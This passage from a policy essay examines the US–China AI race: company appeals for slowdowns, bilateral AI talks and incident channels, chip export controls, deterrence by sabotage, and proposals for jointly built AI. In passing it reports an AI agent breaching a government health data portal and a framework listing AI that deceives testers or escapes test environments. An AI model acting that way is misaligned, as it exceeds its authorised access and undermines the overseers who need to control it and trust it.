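At the end of November, the companies repeated their appeals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes a memo by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Amodei wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, writing that "the only way to ensure universal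 compliance is to mandate it in law." By then, 11 weeks after his first essay, there was no new law or real enforcement.

All these people have interests at stake. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so Amodei's second essay also reached new investors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that he wanted rules only large companies could afford to follow. A limit on everyone's speed could also protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Employees' interests are more mixed, since many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. This makes their warnings somewhat more credible than those of people who might gain money by being believed. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can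 no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

If the companies mean what they say, their race is evidence against the idea that rivals race mainly because they disagree about aims. Their leaders publicly agree that development is too fast, but they continue because none can rely on the others to stop. This is the commitment problem that Fearon illustrated with two gunslingers, and it explains why the companies are asking Congress to act as an enforcer. But a company gains whenever its rivals slow down, so it could call for a joint slowdown without intending to take part. Pauses that set a company back are better evidence of what it wants, and so far these have lasted weeks.

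## What the United States and China have chosen so far

The United States and China lead the world in AI, but neither government seems to have proposed building or owning a powerful system together. President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The experts it interviewed expected the two governments to discuss how to warn each other of accidents, but not technological cooperation.

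In Critch and Russell's argument, states build separate AI systems because they cannot agree on what a shared one should do. The United States and China are building separate systems without having tried to agree on a shared one, so nobody knows whether negotiations would have failed. Their conduct still shows what two rivals with opposed political systems can agree on, and their officials have given reasons for competing.

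The United States and China both set out their positions in July 2025. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance". Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He called for common rules and wider access to the technology, but did not propose a system that the organization's members would own together.

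### From Geneva to an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit any capability "as being a trap".

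That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it didn't seem interested. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI.

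US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in New York that September. China's commerce ministry said they held it within the existing trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which reprints a report by the Chinese state broadcaster. Combining the talks lets negotiators offer a concession on tariffs in return for one on AI, the kind of side payment that Fearon thinks can rescue a deal. However, a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

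Xi visited Washington a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed plans for a channel to handle AI incidents. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

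Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal there. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a company could hide an accident from its government, which then couldn't warn the other country.

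### The Shenzhen meeting and its aftermath

On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release in the next round, and that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Our interests will not always coincide," he said in the same speech, which came without any commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

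Six days later, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying the hardware.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

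A later VOA report adds that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer than Bessent's. It said the two countries should keep AI under human control but named no military limits, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. A commander is "involved" whether approving a whole operation or every strike. Both governments did put the 2024 promise in writing, though it covered fewer decisions.

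At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he accepted that the technology needed watching. China publicly takes the opposite position. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, it backed multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news (*الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*). A state gives up little by calling for global rules while the leading power refuses them, so China's public support is weak evidence of which limits it would accept.

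The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. By 4 December, there seemed to be no public report that the delegations had met or that either side had cancelled.

On 30 November, China restricted exports of certain advanced robots, and hours later the United States warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the measures would test a trade truce due to expire in January. Congress planned to use December's defence bill to track licensed chips and close loopholes that let Chinese users access restricted chips through cloud services, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*.

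American and Chinese officers kept meeting throughout this period. They discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November, and later that month they met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two governments are thus trying to prevent accidents between them while each tries to get ahead. So far, the chip restrictions have been more concrete than anything they have agreed about AI.

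### Whether China is racing for the most powerful systems

The American government plainly says it is in a race. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line Rendall and colleagues quote. It is much less clear that China is racing towards the same goal.

Scott Kennedy, an expert on Chinese business, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" rather than one. In this view, American companies want artificial general intelligence, while Beijing wants AI in factories, robots and household devices. Sullivan also thinks Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that general intelligence was close, which would explain why they found the warnings in Geneva abstract.

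Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China has chosen to lag behind. He says that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained of too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. Investors valued OpenAI at around $800 billion in spring 2026, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, name general intelligence as their goal, whatever the government prefers.

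These explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict similar behaviour. A government that wants superintelligence but has too few chips would use them for smaller, practical models, and so would one that never wanted superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, described the American suspicion to the same newspaper: "is that a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere?"

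The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is the H200. Bessent says they have ordered few of them because China is trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, Beijing seems to value independence from American suppliers more than speed, since a government desperate to win within a year or two would presumably want every H200 it could get. But Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad until Washington acted to stop them, which would have made the H200 less attractive.

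If China is not yet racing to build superintelligence, American talk of a race could help draw it into one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that describing AI development as a race, even when no race exists, could make governments less willing to consult others and more willing to cut corners. Each government might then treat the other's haste as proof of a race. Claims of a "missile gap" in the 1950s had a similar effect, although much of the exaggeration came from the Soviet leader himself.

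China's foreign ministry has made a related complaint. On 14 September, a reporter asked it about Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Its spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. The complaint may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains if it persuades the leader to stop racing.

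The effect of talking about a race is hard to test because Washington has also cut off China's access to the best American chips. That loss would have given China reason to build its own even if nobody had spoken of a race.

### The reasons officials give

Officials rarely explain competition by saying that the two countries want different things from AI. They talk more often about power, security and trade.

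| Reason | From the American side | From the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The 2025 plan calls for testing Chinese models for Communist Party "talking points" | Rules of 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" |
| Relative power | Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead | The commerce ministry says American chip rules aim to suppress China's AI |
| Distrust | A White House memo alleges "industrial-scale" copying of American models | The commerce ministry says sanctions over trade secrets have no factual basis |
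| Commercial gain | Trump fears that global rules would "destroy the tremendous potential" of the technology | The commerce ministry says American restrictions harm companies in both countries |

On the same day in December, American and Chinese officials gave opposite accounts of American policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was pursuing "the strangulation of China" but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region and spoke of access to an important market, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI with rules on chips and remote computing, according to *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

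Both accounts can be accurate. If the United States wants a balance of power that favours it, and AI is an important source of power, then its policy requires China to have weaker AI. That is a conflict over relative position rather than values.

American decisions about which other countries may have advanced chips are better evidence of motive than official statements, because governments choose reasons that sound respectable. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped sales to many friendly democracies, including Switzerland and Poland, partly from fear that chips would leak to China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, and in November approved sales of tens of thousands of top Nvidia chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies with little political freedom.

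American decisions about who can buy AI chips seem to depend less on shared political values than on whether a country could become a rival, whether it would let the chips reach one, and what it would pay. Switzerland's political values are closer to America's than Saudi Arabia's are, but it has not had easier access to chips. Money has even influenced policy towards China. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

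Values may still help determine which countries Washington sees as rivals. It would worry less about a British lead in AI than a Chinese one, partly because it trusts how Britain would use it. So values probably contribute to the race by making the rival's power more frightening, much as they did in 1946. This mechanism differs from the failed negotiation in Critch and Russell's argument.

The two governments also agree, at least on paper, that people should stay in control of AI, which matters a great deal for safety. The Indian Express reports that a Chinese standards committee now lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from test environments among the risks developers should address. Two years earlier, Chinese negotiators had dismissed similar worries as academic. The committee's framework is only guidance, so it may be weak evidence of what Xi or his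 ministers believe. But if the two governments' beliefs about the danger have moved closer, that has not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls.

### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Amodei proposes that democracies stay ahead and use part of their lead to build AI more safely. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies the buffer to do this. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he combined a slower pace with measures against China: blocking chip sales, preventing theft of models, and restricting distillation (training one model on another's answers).

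This strategy has the practical advantage of not depending on Chinese promises. It relies on values more openly than the other two strategies in this debate, because Amodei thinks it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy gets the technology first.

But methods that extend a lead may also make the rival more hostile. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader in a race where everyone's capability is known can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6. If chip controls then increase the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

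Someone must also decide to use the lead to slow down. Anthropic has delayed its own work by some weeks, as described earlier, but Bessent and Trump talk about preserving the American lead. Six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to the Romanian news site Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These measures could catch dangerous behaviour, but they do not require any company to slow down.

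China is unlikely to see this strategy as a neutral safety measure. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the safety benefits of Amodei's plan against its effect on competition. A Chinese official who already thinks American proposals are traps would find support for that view in an essay proposing both caution and a chip blockade.

### Racing as self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against the race by starting from its supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. If a rival shares this belief, it has a strong reason to attack before the system is finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also be very hard for its makers to control. If they did control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy.

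Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if it knew the other would too, and races only because it fears being left behind. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues' model also produces a trust dilemma when a catastrophe is moderately bad. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the two governments can stop racing without sharing values, but they need a way to reassure each other.

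The argument is strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who expects a large but not overwhelming advantage could accept the race but doubt that it would lead to war. A government confident in its engineers might accept the first premise but still put the risk of losing control at only a few per cent.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but are more cautious about war. They name three dangers of racing: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of the technology. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, each side may misjudge the balance and enter a conflict it wrongly expects to win.

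However, they doubt that either country would readily start a preventive war. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres to stop apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily risky. War would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 when it feared a shift in the balance of power.

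This means the leaders who worry least about superintelligence are the least likely to attack, although they may be careless about safety. Persuading leaders that AI could be decisive might make them more careful, but could also make them more willing to strike first.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using this danger as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state would watch the other's most advanced projects. If one seemed close to giving its owner dominance, the other would disrupt it, at first with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, possibly with strikes on data centres. Each state would then expect its rival to wreck any attempt at dominance,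 and so would have little to gain from trying.

The strategy does not require agreement about values, and hostility makes the threat more believable. Suppose a rival left alone is certain to finish first, with a system that has a 70% chance of being safe. An attack might lead to general ruin, but would otherwise restore an even race. In the earlier lottery example, an even race was worth 0.35 when enmity was 1 and 0.525 when it was 0.5. When enmity is 1, waiting is worth nothing, so attacking is better than waiting unless ruin is certain. When enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.35, so attacking is better only if the chance of ruin is below one third.

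The practical problems are harder, because each state must be able to tell how close its rival is to building powerful AI, though AI progress is easy to hide, and both must know roughly what would provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites and finish it quickly, all of which would make a race more dangerous.

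Accidents could also look like sabotage. If a runaway American agent disrupted a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered it. The American government could use the planned incident channel to explain what had happened. But a government that had ordered an attack would give the same explanation, so the channel would be most useful if it carried technical evidence as well as assurances.

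Wang now leads AI development at Meta. In a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI a thousand times smarter than people. Sabotage might prevent one state from dominating the other with such a system, but it would not help either state control one that was already running.

### Proposals to build together

Researchers outside government have suggested several ways for countries to build advanced AI together. Each proposal has to specify who owns the system and who decides what it should do.

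| Proposal | Owner | Who sets the aims | How it treats value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China laboratory | Both countries | Each country, for its own version | Lets each version keep its own values |
| MAGIC, a multinational consortium | All member states | A common governing body | Leaves most of it to negotiation |
| A CERN for AI | Member states | Mostly researchers, under a council | Avoids it by concentrating on research |
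| An Intelsat for AI | The United States and partners | Members, by weighted votes | Starts with countries that largely agree |

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, described earlier, is particularly well suited to countries with different rules. A Chinese chatbot has to follow Communist Party limits on political content, and an American government agency would not accept those limits. Two versions of one base model could satisfy both countries. But if the versions acted in the world instead of only answering questions, their aims could conflict, and the two countries would again own rival systems, though of about equal strength.

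Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most ambitious plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Only one highly secure institution could lawfully develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban everywhere else. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 and would face the same trouble with inspections and with the order in which states gave up their own programmes. The choice of the system's aims would also matter more, because a country that disliked the common system would have no lawful alternative.

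Other proposals are based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states share its costs, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. These rules work because a discovery in particle physics doesn't help one government against another. An AI centre could not safely publish a model that helped people make weapons, and if it kept the model secret, its members would have to decide who could use it.

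The CERN model suits joint safety research better. Lewis Ho and colleagues consider a project of this kind in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Its members could study how to test or control AI systems without agreeing on what the systems should be for. The researchers would still need access to powerful models, which companies and governments may not want to show to foreigners.

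Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests the satellite network as a template in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States would lead a project with allied countries and have more votes than any other member. Washington would find this more acceptable than a body in which it could easily be outvoted. The project would limit disagreement over values mainly by choosing members that disagree less, so China would probably see it as a stronger rival, as the Soviet Union saw Intelsat. The project could still make the race safer if it merged several competing programmes, since fewer teams usually means less risk in the 2013 model.

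Critch and Russell's theorem assumes a complete policy written in advance, and none of these plans depends on one. A council can vote on each new problem as it arises, and members who disagree about values can compromise on that one question. But this works only while the system waits for the council. If the system had to respond to a cyberattack in seconds, the members would need to have agreed beforehand on its response.

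The closest the United States and China have come to a CERN-style project is their plan to exchange methods for testing AI models. They could test models together without agreeing on what a good society is, and each country would benefit if the other's systems were less likely to escape. But a good test of what a model can do also reveals how advanced it is, and American policy is to keep China behind in AI.
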